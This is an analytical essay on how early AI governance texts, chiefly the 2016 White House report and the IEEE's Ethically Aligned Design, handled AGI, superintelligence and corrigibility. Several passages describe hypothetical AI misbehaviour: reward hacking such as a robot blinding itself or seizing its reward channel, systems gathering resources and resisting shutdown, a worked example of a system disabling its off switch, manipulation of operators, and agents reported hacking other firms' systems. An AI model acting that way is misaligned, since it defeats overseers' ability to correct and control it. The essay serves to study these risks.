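# How early AI governance statements treated artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

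## What the statements are and what they say about future systems

AI governance statements are documents in which a government, a professional body, a company or a group of experts sets out how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. Most of the early ones appeared between 2016 and 2021. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* places the height of the activity at around 2015 to 2020, when national governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies) all saw a need for written ethical principles. The early statements dealt mainly with near-term harms from systems already in use or close to it, such as discrimination, surveillance and accidents. A few also addressed machines at least as capable as people. Those passages are usually short, and it is often hard to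 tell whether they oblige anyone to do anything.

### The terms, and the argument that connects them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. At first, a small group of researchers used the term. They have run a conference series under that name since 2008, when most of the field had given up on building such systems. The term has since become common, though the encyclopedia's entry, revised in early 2026, still treats it as an open question whether AI is on course for general intelligence.

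Authors set different thresholds for advanced AI. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided the term AGI because it would have tied their questionnaire to one camp. A machine could meet their definition and still fall short of AGI, since carrying out most professions does not require the ability to do the full range of cognitive tasks.

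Superintelligence is usually defined by reference to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which "tentatively" described it as an intellect whose cognitive abilities far surpass those of people in "virtually all domains of interest". *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016), written for a policy audience, added that such a system could bring revolutionary technological and economic advances far faster than people are used to.

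The step from AGI to superintelligence usually runs through recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for it. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later authors usually date to 1965, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument has four steps:

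1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
4. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

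The organism.earth collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the passage just before its final proviso, and without the proviso the argument reads as a simple promise.

Step three is the weak point, because the fact that a machine can design a better machine does not settle how much better the new one will be. If each generation's gain is half the size of the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first, and progress stalls. If the gains stay the same size or grow, there is no such ceiling. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, granted that diminishing returns work against self-improvement but still expected a fast rise. They thought software was the bottleneck, so by the time someone wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies at high speed. This is a guess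 about engineering that Good's logic cannot confirm. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Good's argument leads to this risk only if one also assumes that a superintelligent system would do people serious harm. Yudkowsky and colleagues worried that a system would harm people through indifference, and dismissed the robot rebellion of films. They argued that a system pursuing almost any goal can find a use for energy and materials, which people also need to live. They added that an unsafe system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop.

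The usual answer is alignment, which means that a system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people could hardly control a superintelligent system once it was running, so most of the discussion is about how to get its values right at the design stage. Corrigibility is a more modest aim, which requires only that a system let its operators correct it or shut it down. Good's word "docile" seems to cover a little of both.

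### How the concern reached institutions before 2016

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures. Its president, Eric Horvitz, commissioned the study and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel's 25 members were all established researchers. In its published charge, AAAI cited Good's intelligence explosion and asked the panel to consider machines that match or surpass human intelligence, respond to fears about loss of human control, and reflect on the value of research guidelines and of policies that constrain autonomous systems.

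Members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. The chairs liked the symbolism but said the circumstances differed, because the biologists had met during a moratorium on fast-moving research, while AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions wanted scientists to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, and to turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Panellists agreed, however, that more research into verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable, and some wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical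 work on how likely one was. The chairs proposed no guidelines for very capable systems, although the panel's charge had expressly raised them. They called their text an interim report, and AAAI's page on the panel still has no final version, only that report, some slides and a newspaper article.

The finding deserves some weight as a record of what leading researchers believed in 2009, but it is weaker evidence about the risk itself because the chairs gave the panel's judgement without explaining its reasoning. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency" and had thought the warnings, which came from outside the field, were too alarmist. He wrote that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work.

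Outside the universities, the people who were most worried did not ask for rules either. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote for the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They judged that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce, given the benefits and competitive advantage of advanced AI. They focused mainly on the technical problem of building systems with stable, benevolent motives, and listed international cooperation among several topics for study. Both the sceptics and the most worried therefore recommended research and gave governments little they could turn into regulation.

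Müller and Bostrom surveyed expert opinion in 2012 and 2013, sending questionnaires to 549 people in four groups and receiving 170 replies. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 75 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at 31 per cent.

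However, the sample leaned towards believers in AGI. Seventy-two of the replies came from participants in conferences on AGI. Only 29 of the hundred most-cited AI authors answered, and they were more cautious: they gave a median date of 2050, a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence within the following 30 years, and an 8 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, compared with 18 per cent in the whole sample. Bostrom and colleagues later cited the survey, together with a newer one, for the majority view "within the machine learning community" and repeated the 75 per cent figure, but the replies don't support such a broad claim.

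By the middle of the decade, some respected institutions had begun to take the subject seriously. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced Stanford University's new century-long study of AI back to the AAAI panel, and an open letter in 2015 urged researchers to work on making AI beneficial as well as capable. Bostrom and colleagues followed in 2016 with the first version of their paper. They took "governance" to include the norms and arrangements of firms, investors and non-governmental organisations as well as the actions of states. These were broadly the groups that would soon start publishing principles.

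### Kinds of statement, and soft law

Officials write government reports, such as the White House's 2016 report, largely to advise their own administration. These reports can guide agencies, but the next administration can drop them without repealing anything. Professional associations write guidelines for practitioners in their field. The IEEE, the largest association of electrical and electronics engineers, produced one, and engineers can turn parts of such guidelines into technical standards. Specialists appointed by a public authority write expert-group guidelines, such as the European Union's 2019 guidelines, and the authority may decline their advice.

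A company charter, such as OpenAI's of 2018, makes clear who must act, but the company also interprets its own promise and can rewrite it. States negotiate intergovernmental recommendations through bodies such as the OECD or UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. These recommendations carry political weight, but they leave little room for contested forecasts because dozens of governments must accept the wording.

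Some of the cases fit these categories loosely. Conference participants endorsed the Asilomar principles of 2017. A Beijing research academy issued the Beijing principles of 2019 with universities and companies. The United Kingdom produced a series of documents of several kinds.

Nearly all of these early statements are soft law, meaning principles, recommendations and declarations that guide conduct but that courts cannot enforce. A party that breaks its obligations under a statute or treaty may face a judge, a fine or a formal dispute, while one that ignores a principle risks embarrassment, pressure from peers or losing a customer that requires compliance. However, soft law is quick to write, and parties that would refuse a binding text will sign it.

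A nonbinding statement can also become binding, for example when a legislature adopts its wording or a buyer writes it into a contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, back to the expert group that wrote the 2019 guidelines. The scholars it cites range from those who consider AI principles meaningless and toothless to those who consider them useful work in progress. Which view is right for a given text depends on its wording and on what people did with it afterwards.

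### Six questions to put to a statement

The same six questions make documents of such different kinds comparable.

1. Do the drafters name a future system, and do they define it?
2. What do they claim about its likelihood and its date?
3. What harm do they fear?
4. Who must do what, and how strong is the verb?
5. What is the trigger, the event or condition that brings the duty into force?
6. Who checks, and what follows a breach?

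The verb in the fourth question matters a good deal. "Must" leaves no choice, while "should" lets duty-holders depart from the rule for a reason, and in soft law they may never have to give that reason. "Encourage" is weaker still, because a government that encourages companies to test their systems has done its part by saying so, even if no company runs a test.

An invented example is "Developers should take appropriate precautions before any AI system reaches human-level performance." The sentence mentions a future system but does not define it, and "human-level performance" could mean performance at chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997. It gives no likelihood, date or harm. It places a duty on "developers" without naming any, and lets them decide which precautions are appropriate. They must act before a system reaches human-level performance, but without a measure of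 that performance, nobody can tell when it is near. The sentence also gives no one the job of checking compliance and sets no consequence for a breach.

A second invented statement reads, "A company must give the regulator its safety results before releasing any model that passes test T, and the regulator may forbid the release." The last three questions have firm answers here, although the statement never mentions AGI. One reason to keep the questions about description separate from the questions about duty is that a rule can bind the builders of very capable systems without naming such systems, while a text that discusses superintelligence at length may impose no duties on anyone.

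### Three senses of "near-term" and "long-term"

Writers throughout the literature use "near-term" and "long-term" for at least three different contrasts. One is when a harm occurs, such as next year or next century. Another is how capable the system causing it is, such as a credit-scoring program or a superintelligence. A third is how certain the evidence is, with "near-term" meaning documented and "long-term" meaning conjectural.

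The senses of "long-term" often occur together, so it is easy to shift from one to another without noticing. Horvitz described one team on the AAAI panel as exploring "more speculative long-term outcomes", which combines distance in time with uncertainty. Bostrom and colleagues contrasted near-term developments with a transition to superintelligence, which is mainly a difference in capability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it "does not really matter" to the long-term literature whether a catastrophe comes in 3 years, 30 or 3,000, so "long-term" there does not depend on the date at all.

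These senses do not always coincide. The AAAI subgroup on shorter-term challenges discussed malicious software that would use machine learning to study its victims. Horvitz and Selman placed this among the near-term problems, while noting that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet attempted it. The harm was expected soon and did not require general intelligence, but the case for it still rested on conjecture.

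The capability sense of "long-term risk" is the most useful for reading documents that are several years old. In this sense, the term means risk from systems much more capable than those that existed when the document was written, whether or not that risk is far away. A drafter in 2017 who called a danger "long-term" may have meant only that no machine of the day could cause it, but a reader who thought the word referred to time would have concluded that there were decades to prepare. The later dispute over whether concern about long-term risk draws attention away from present harms is partly due to the same ambiguity.

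## The White House report of 2016: little effect on current policy

On 12 October 2016, in the last months of Barack Obama's presidency, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. One of the council's subcommittees wrote the report, and its Committee on Technology reviewed and agreed with it. Most of the report deals with drones, self-driving cars, criminal sentencing, research funding and jobs. It discusses AGI for about a page and returns to the subject later, in considering how officials might get advance warning of such a system.

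### The passage on General AI

The White House report mostly uses the term "General AI" for AGI, and defines it as a "notional" future system whose apparent intelligence is "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks". It calls systems built for particular tasks "Narrow AI" and describes a wide gap between the two.

In the report's covering letter, John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, called broad human-level machine intelligence "very unlikely" in the next 20 years, or before October 2036. In the body of the report, the Committee on Technology endorsed what it described as a consensus of private-sector experts that General AI was at least decades away.

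The support for these forecasts is thin. The report's footnote on the consensus cites no survey and gives a range of expert dates from 2030 to centuries away, the earliest of which is well within the 20 years. Elsewhere the report cites Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which half the respondents put the chance at 50 per cent or more by 2040. Even odds by 2040 are hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036, unless nearly all the probability falls in the last four years. The report also misdescribes the survey's sample and question by presenting it as a survey of AI researchers about General AI.

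The report did give reasons to distrust early dates for General AI. It noted that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, when it actually took 40. It also cited a review of 95 predictions in which most forecasters had expected General AI in about 20 years. But it cited another review, of technology forecasts in general, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead rarely did better than a coin toss, and this counts against a confident late date as much as an early one.

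The report's account of the intelligence explosion follows Good's argument without naming him. A footnote adds that such growth might not be possible, and that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually even after passing the human level. The report then describes two possible futures. In one, people lose control of superintelligent machines and perhaps die out. In the other, which it attributes to "many researchers", intelligent systems work as helpers and teammates, and their designers have made them safe and ethical. The report treats these as rival views, but the second is largely what safety researchers are trying to bring about, and people who fear the first have every reason to want it.

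The committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent General AI should have "little impact on current policy". By the end of the same paragraph, it took a milder position, that prudence requires "some attention" to harmful superintelligence but such concerns should not be "the main driver" of policy. The second wording would still allow these concerns to affect policy considerably.

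### The workshops and the public responses

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) held five public workshops with universities and other partners between 24 May and 7 July 2016. More than 2,000 people attended in person.

Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, described the first two for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni opened the series by arguing that there was plenty of time to deal with AGI later, and that people should work on jobs and privacy now. When an audience member questioned him, he conceded that software would behave in more unexpected ways as it grew more complex. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who led an ethics panel at the AI company Lucid, thought work on current problems overlapped with work on later ones, because showing how a machine-learning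 system reaches its decisions would protect citizens' rights now and also make later systems easier to understand.

The fourth workshop, in Pittsburgh, was about safety and control. Dario Amodei, first author of the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", spoke there, and the report quotes his paper at length. The paper describes a cleaning robot that goes wrong in several ways. If its owner rewards it for an environment free of messes, the robot might switch off its vision so that it finds none. A robot can fail like this without general intelligence, but the same fault would be far more serious in a much more capable system.

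OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) also invited written comments of up to 2,000 words by 22 July, and OSTP received 161 responses. According to the White House report, respondents generally agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time.

*White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has extracts from the responses on safety and long-term outcomes. MIRI is an interested party, so its selection shows the range of opinion but not how common each view was. The AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, much as its panel had reported in 2009. It still wanted the government to fund AI safety engineering and to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings. The Niskanen Center, a Washington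 think tank, urged officials not to talk about a speculative risk as if it were a known one. The US Chamber of Commerce attributed fears of rogue AI to the idea that machines could become sentient. This is a poor answer to people like Amodei, because a robot can exploit flaws in its reward function without being conscious.

Others wanted early research. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford named four topics that it considered ready for funding:

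- how to supervise a system when human feedback is scarce;
- how to make sure it does not resist interruption;
- how to stop it from taking destructive shortcuts to its goal;
- how to infer what its users want.

The first and third are also in Amodei's paper, which Alex Kozak of X, a Google sister company, recommended as a guide to building safer products. So people worried about superintelligence and people developing commercial products shared at least part of a research agenda. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI asked for public funding before serious problems occurred. The most hostile comment on AGI in MIRI's selection came from Manuel Beltran of Boeing, who thought AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

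### Milestones, and what Obama hoped to get from them

The report's most concrete proposals about General AI concern warning signs. Officials asked researchers how the government could tell that General AI was approaching, and got three kinds of answer. Some researchers expected single systems to handle ever broader and less structured tasks, and suggested that one milestone would be a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others looked for one method that could do the work of several separate ones. A third group would watch for solutions to particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to others. The report gives the example of a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and then learns much faster to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

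The report recommended that the subcommittee monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials and keep its list of milestones up to date. It also recommended that the government watch for the same milestones in other countries, and that companies tell the government about their general progress, including whether any milestone was likely soon.

The White House report makes clear who is responsible, but their only duties are to monitor progress and report on it. It does not say what anyone should do once a system reaches a milestone. It also relies on companies to volunteer information, while warning that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and progress harder to follow.

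Obama explained this approach in an interview with *Wired*, which MIRI quoted. He thought general AI was a reasonably long way off, and he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. But he also saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks that would indicate some general intelligence". If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, their children or grandchildren could work out what to do.

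Benchmarks can protect people only if the warning comes early enough for them to prepare. Obama assumed decades of notice. If Good was right about the intelligence explosion, the last stage could be much quicker, and a benchmark reached near the end would come too late to help.

### The research plan issued the same day

Kirkpatrick (2016) noted in *The White House sizes up the future of artificial intelligence* that the administration released a second document on 12 October. In that document, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016), a separate task force set priorities for federally funded research.

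The task force treated advanced systems as an ordinary research problem. Under the heading of long-term safety and value alignment, it wrote that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement". It defined this as software making substantial changes to itself without human programmers, which is looser than the usual meaning, because a program can rewrite itself without getting any better at doing so. It called for research on four things:

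1. designs that monitor a system's own behaviour and check it against the original goals of its designers;
2. ways to confine a system so that it cannot get out while people are evaluating it;
3. methods by which a system can infer the values and intentions of its users;
4. value frameworks that provably survive when a system modifies itself.

The fourth item is the most ambitious. The task force wanted proof that a system able to rewrite its own code would not rewrite the part that holds its goals.

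This is consistent with the main report, which also favoured research on longer-term capabilities. But the task force also listed the pursuit of general-purpose AI among its long-term investments. It noted that most researchers thought general AI was decades away and concluded that achieving it would take a sustained effort. The task force thus treated the long timescale as a reason to start funding the technology, whereas the main report had treated it as a reason to let the risk have little effect on policy.

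The safety passage came with no budget, deadline or responsible agency. The plan's two formal recommendations were to develop a framework for implementing the plan and to study the research workforce. The plan still outlasted the administration that wrote it. According to *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a June 2019 update kept most of the 2016 text and added a strategy on public-private partnerships. Another update came out in 2023. In April 2025 NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, asked the public how to rewrite the 2023 version to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader in AI".

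### Would the right policies be the same either way?

The committee's main argument for "little impact" was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It held that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. If this is right, officials do not have to decide whether superintelligence is coming, which nobody could have settled in 2016.

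Whether the report is right depends on what each measure costs and what it does. Suppose, using invented numbers in a single unit, that a measure costs 1 and brings 0.6 in near-term benefit, a net loss of 0.4. Suppose also that, if the fears are justified, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, which is an expected loss of 10. If the measure removes a tenth of that expected loss, it brings a further benefit of 1, and the net loss becomes a net gain of 0.6.

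The measure therefore has a net benefit only if the fears are justified. If a government is unsure and gives them a probability *q* of being justified, the measure's expected net value is 0.6 + *q* − 1, or *q* − 0.4, so it is worth adopting if *q* is above 40 per cent. In this case, the government's decision depends on how it answers the question about the future.

Other measures behave differently. The table compares the one above with three more, also invented and also costing 1 each.

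| Invented measure | Near-term benefit | Long-term effect if the fears are justified | Net value if they are not justified | Net value if they are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing that already pays for itself | 1.3 | +1 | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| The measure described above | 0.6 | +1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| A rule with little bearing on advanced systems | 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Funding that brings general AI sooner | 1.5 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

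The committee's argument holds for the safety testing, which is worth doing even if long-term effects are ignored, and for the rule, which is not worth adopting even if they are counted. It fails for the other two measures, because their long-term effects are large enough to reverse the decision. Even a small change in the likelihood of a very large loss can be enough to do so. The claim that the policies are "almost exactly the same" is therefore true only if few real measures are like these two, and the committee did not examine any measures to show this.

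This position was defensible in 2016. Nobody could point to a regulation that would reliably make a superintelligent system safer, so most available measures had a long-term benefit that was close to zero or unknown. Research was the obvious exception, and the committee recommended it. Waiting also seemed to carry little risk if General AI was decades off, because later officials would know more.

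However, two governments can have the same list of policies and very different budgets. One that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy might spend a little on long-term safety research, while one that takes the fears seriously would spend far more. Some measures also take years to prepare, such as training expert inspectors and giving them legal powers, so a government that waits for a milestone may start too late. The two governments could also disagree about whether to support General AI itself, as in the last row of the table. Finally, the argument depends on the forecast, which covers only the near to medium term. If General AI could arrive within that period, there is little reason to wait.

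### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, replied six weeks after the report came out with *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016). The report had compared AI's promise with the effect of mobile computing. Hibbard wrote that a better comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. This was a little unfair, since the report's comparison was about the social benefits of current applications. He also suspected OSTP of playing down AI's impact to avoid alarming the public, but gave no evidence.

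Hibbard's point about policy is stronger. He argued that the report's low estimate of AI's impact had led to weak recommendations on transparency, which mainly concerned open data and the decision systems that state and local governments buy with federal money. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He also wanted the government to detect and analyse all powerful systems, as it already did with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

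He acknowledged that openness could help malicious people build dangerous systems, but replied that respectable companies also hide wrongdoing in secret software, as Volkswagen did to cheat on emissions tests. This example shows that secrecy can cause harm, but not that openness would cause less.

His detection programme is nonetheless a good counterexample to the committee's argument. It would have been expensive and hard to justify for the narrow systems of 2016. But a government that expected superintelligence would want such a programme early, because it could not rely on companies to report their own progress. The committee asked companies only to keep the government informed.

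### The forecast ten years on

Half of the 20 years have passed, and current forecasts disagree about whether general AI will arrive in the other half. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, forecast the "first general AI system" for October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters, and a less demanding "weakly general AI" for August 2028. These dates are medians, so Metaculus users think it more likely than not that general AI will arrive before the White House's 20 years are up.

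The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, got much later dates from the panel it surveyed in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert put the date at 2050, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record of prediction, put it at 2047. Both dates fit "at least decades" from 2016. They do not show that the panellists would call AGI before 2036 "very unlikely", because a median date does not indicate how much probability they gave to earlier years.

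Differing definitions explain part of the gap. The institute asked about a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a higher standard than matching an ordinary person. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The 2016 forecast has not been proven wrong, but it is no longer a consensus. That affects the committee's policy argument even if the later dates turn out to be right, because a government that gives serious weight to a 2032 date for general AI cannot leave the issue to later generations.

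### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment one page long. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amodei, the speaker at the Pittsburgh workshop ten years earlier, signed as head of Anthropic. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out its four layers of control:

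1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keeps them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

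These duties are far more specific than anything the 2016 committee asked of industry. They apply throughout training and deployment, so they take effect without anyone first having to decide whether a system counts as AGI.

The Accord is weak on enforcement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so standards could vary widely. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the Accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. The Accord's four layers also set no level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or withhold it.

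The Accord's title is misleading if one takes "super intelligence" in its usual sense. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, so officials may now use it for ordinary software. The Accord covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, whether or not they greatly exceed human performance. The 2016 committee carefully defined the future system it discussed but attached few duties to it. The Accord's signatories accepted more duties in 2026, before the government had defined "super intelligence".

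The Accord also fits the committee's advice to start with risks that are already visible. It came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Near-term risks therefore justify a control against unintended hacking, whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and wrote that turning the four layers into law might make sense over time. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). His order also calls for a proposed federal definition of super intelligence within 60 days, by 28 November.

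## The IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design: a chapter on AGI, 2016 to 2019

Two months after the White House report, on 13 December 2016, the IEEE published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long guide to ethics for people who build AI. It included a seven-page chapter called "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". The White House committee had treated superintelligence as a minor influence on policy. The IEEE's volunteers gave no date or probability for superintelligence and went straight to what engineers should do.

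### The Initiative and its committees

The IEEE launched its Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in April 2016. It said it aimed to get past both "paranoia" and "uncritical admiration", and to show that attention to ethics would help innovation and reduce fear. The Initiative wrote and revised *Ethically Aligned Design* and proposed technical standards.

Volunteers worked in committees, one for each chapter. Each committee listed the issues in its field, gave background on them and offered "candidate recommendations". The IEEE then asked the public for comments, and the committees revised their drafts. More than 100 people from universities, companies and government wrote the first version. A co-chair of the General Principles committee, writing in *Ethically Aligned Design* (Robohub, 2016), welcomed the IEEE's international reach because most earlier efforts had been national.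 He also noted that the IEEE's standards association was responsible for the Wi-Fi standard.

The chapter on AGI shows what one committee thought and was never an IEEE rule. The 2019 edition states that the views in it may differ from the IEEE's official position. The drafts could still have led to standards or regulation, because IEEE-SA (2018), the standards association, said it would take the Initiative's material to regulators, standards developers and intergovernmental bodies.

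### Unintended behaviour and corrigibility

The IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) discussed "future highly capable AI systems" and treated capability as a matter of degree, without saying where AGI begins. It considered a system more capable if it could optimise a more complex objective function (the score the system works to raise) with greater autonomy and in more domains.

The chapter's first issue was that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. The committee took its examples from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper by Amodei and colleagues that the White House had also quoted. A system might take control of the channel that delivers its reward, fail when conditions differ from those it trained in, or try something harmful while learning by trial and error.

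The committee also discussed a more contested idea, which Yudkowsky and colleagues had already described, that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources. It cited papers by Steve Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012), who argued that a system would also have a reason to protect itself. For example, a system that runs a factory to maximise output produces nothing if someone switches it off. The committee thought that sufficiently capable systems would probably gather resources and protect themselves unless their objective function discouraged it. The argument assumes a system that consistently pursues one goal through long plans, and it is much weaker for a system that answers one question at a time.

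The committee asked all AI research teams to pursue five goals:

1. contribute to research on concrete safety problems;
2. make systems transparent, so that operators can understand their reasoning;
3. build secure environments, or "boxes", for developing and testing potentially unsafe systems;
4. make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar conditions or a sudden gain in their own capability;
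5. ensure that systems are corrigible.

The committee defined the fifth goal, corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues (2015) did. Under their definition, a corrigible system helps its operators correct it or shut it down, or at least does not resist.

An invented example shows why this is hard. Suppose a system earns 10 points for finishing a task, earns none if its operators shut it down first, and loses 1 point if it disables the off switch. When the operators are about to press the switch, the system gets 9 points by disabling it and 0 by leaving it alone, so a system that maximises its score will disable it.

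The designers could award points for being shut down, but 12 points would be too many, because the system would then score higher by alarming its operators into pressing the shutdown switch. With exactly 10 points, it gains nothing by resisting shutdown or provoking it, but it also gains nothing by repairing a broken switch or putting one in any new system it builds. The committee used "ensure" for corrigibility and the weaker verbs "contribute" and "work to" for the other four goals, but it offered no method for achieving corrigibility.

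### Safety from the start

The second issue was that safety may be difficult to add later. The committee's main analogy was the way the programming language C stores text. C's designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special null character, which saved memory and made for elegant code. A program that copies such text continues until it reaches the null. If the text is longer than the space set aside for it, the copy overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the text carefully may be able to take over the program. The designers could instead have stored the text's length at the front, which would have let programs check for room before copying.

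The committee suggested that C's designers might have avoided this lasting weakness if they had been thinking about security. That slightly overstates the benefit of the alternative, since a stored length makes the check easy but does not force programmers to do it. But the analogy illustrates the point about timing well, because the choice was easy to change at the beginning and much harder to change once large amounts of software depended on it.

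AI teams are in a harder position than C's designers, who could compare two known formats. The committee wanted teams to choose development methods that produce easily aligned systems, which requires knowing which methods those are. It imagined a range from brains, which natural selection produced by blind search and which are very hard to understand or rebuild, to perfectly rational, understandable machines. It expected real systems to fall in between. Developers have since built frontier AI mainly by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a system's internal numbers to reduce its errors, so these systems are closer to the brain end. A team that followed the advice strictly might have had to give up the field's most successful method.

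The committee also recommended that potentially dangerous systems be "safe by design", meaning that the extra precautions would be unnecessary if everything went to plan. It gave the example of a system that would not qualify because it has strong incentives to manipulate its operators and is prevented only by the limits its designers placed on its actions. The committee still wanted boxes, tripwires, monitors and limits on action, but only as fail-safes. This standard is demanding because a team has to understand what its system is inclined to do as well as what it is able to do.

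### Review boards and Bostrom's principle

The third issue was that researchers would face harder ethical and safety questions as AI systems improved, including whether some of those systems might matter morally. The committee added that researchers tend to be optimistic about their own work. It therefore recommended involving review boards of impartial experts, like those in medicine and social science, from the start of any project to build very capable, autonomous systems.

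The most original part of the chapter is a short passage about triggers. Boards and researchers should decide in advance which events will lead to a special review, and the committee gave three examples:

- the system dramatically outperforms expectations;
- it improves itself rapidly;
- it shows a failure of corrigibility.

Choosing these events in advance is a sensible guard against optimism, since people who have just had a spectacular result are poorly placed to judge whether it is alarming. But the committee did not say how to measure "dramatically" or "rapidly". It also did not say who would appoint the board or whether its findings would be public, and it gave the board no power to stop a project.

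The committee named Google DeepMind and Lucid as organisations that already had boards. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who led Lucid's ethics panel in 2016, was the Initiative's vice-chair by 2019.

In the same passage, the committee advised teams to choose designs that would lead to good outcomes whatever the moral character of the people running them. It did not discuss how this advice conflicts with corrigibility. Bad operators can use a system for harm if it lets them modify it freely. But a system built to refuse bad instructions may also refuse a justified correction. A designer might compromise by letting any operator shut the system down but requiring several people to agree before anyone changes its goals.

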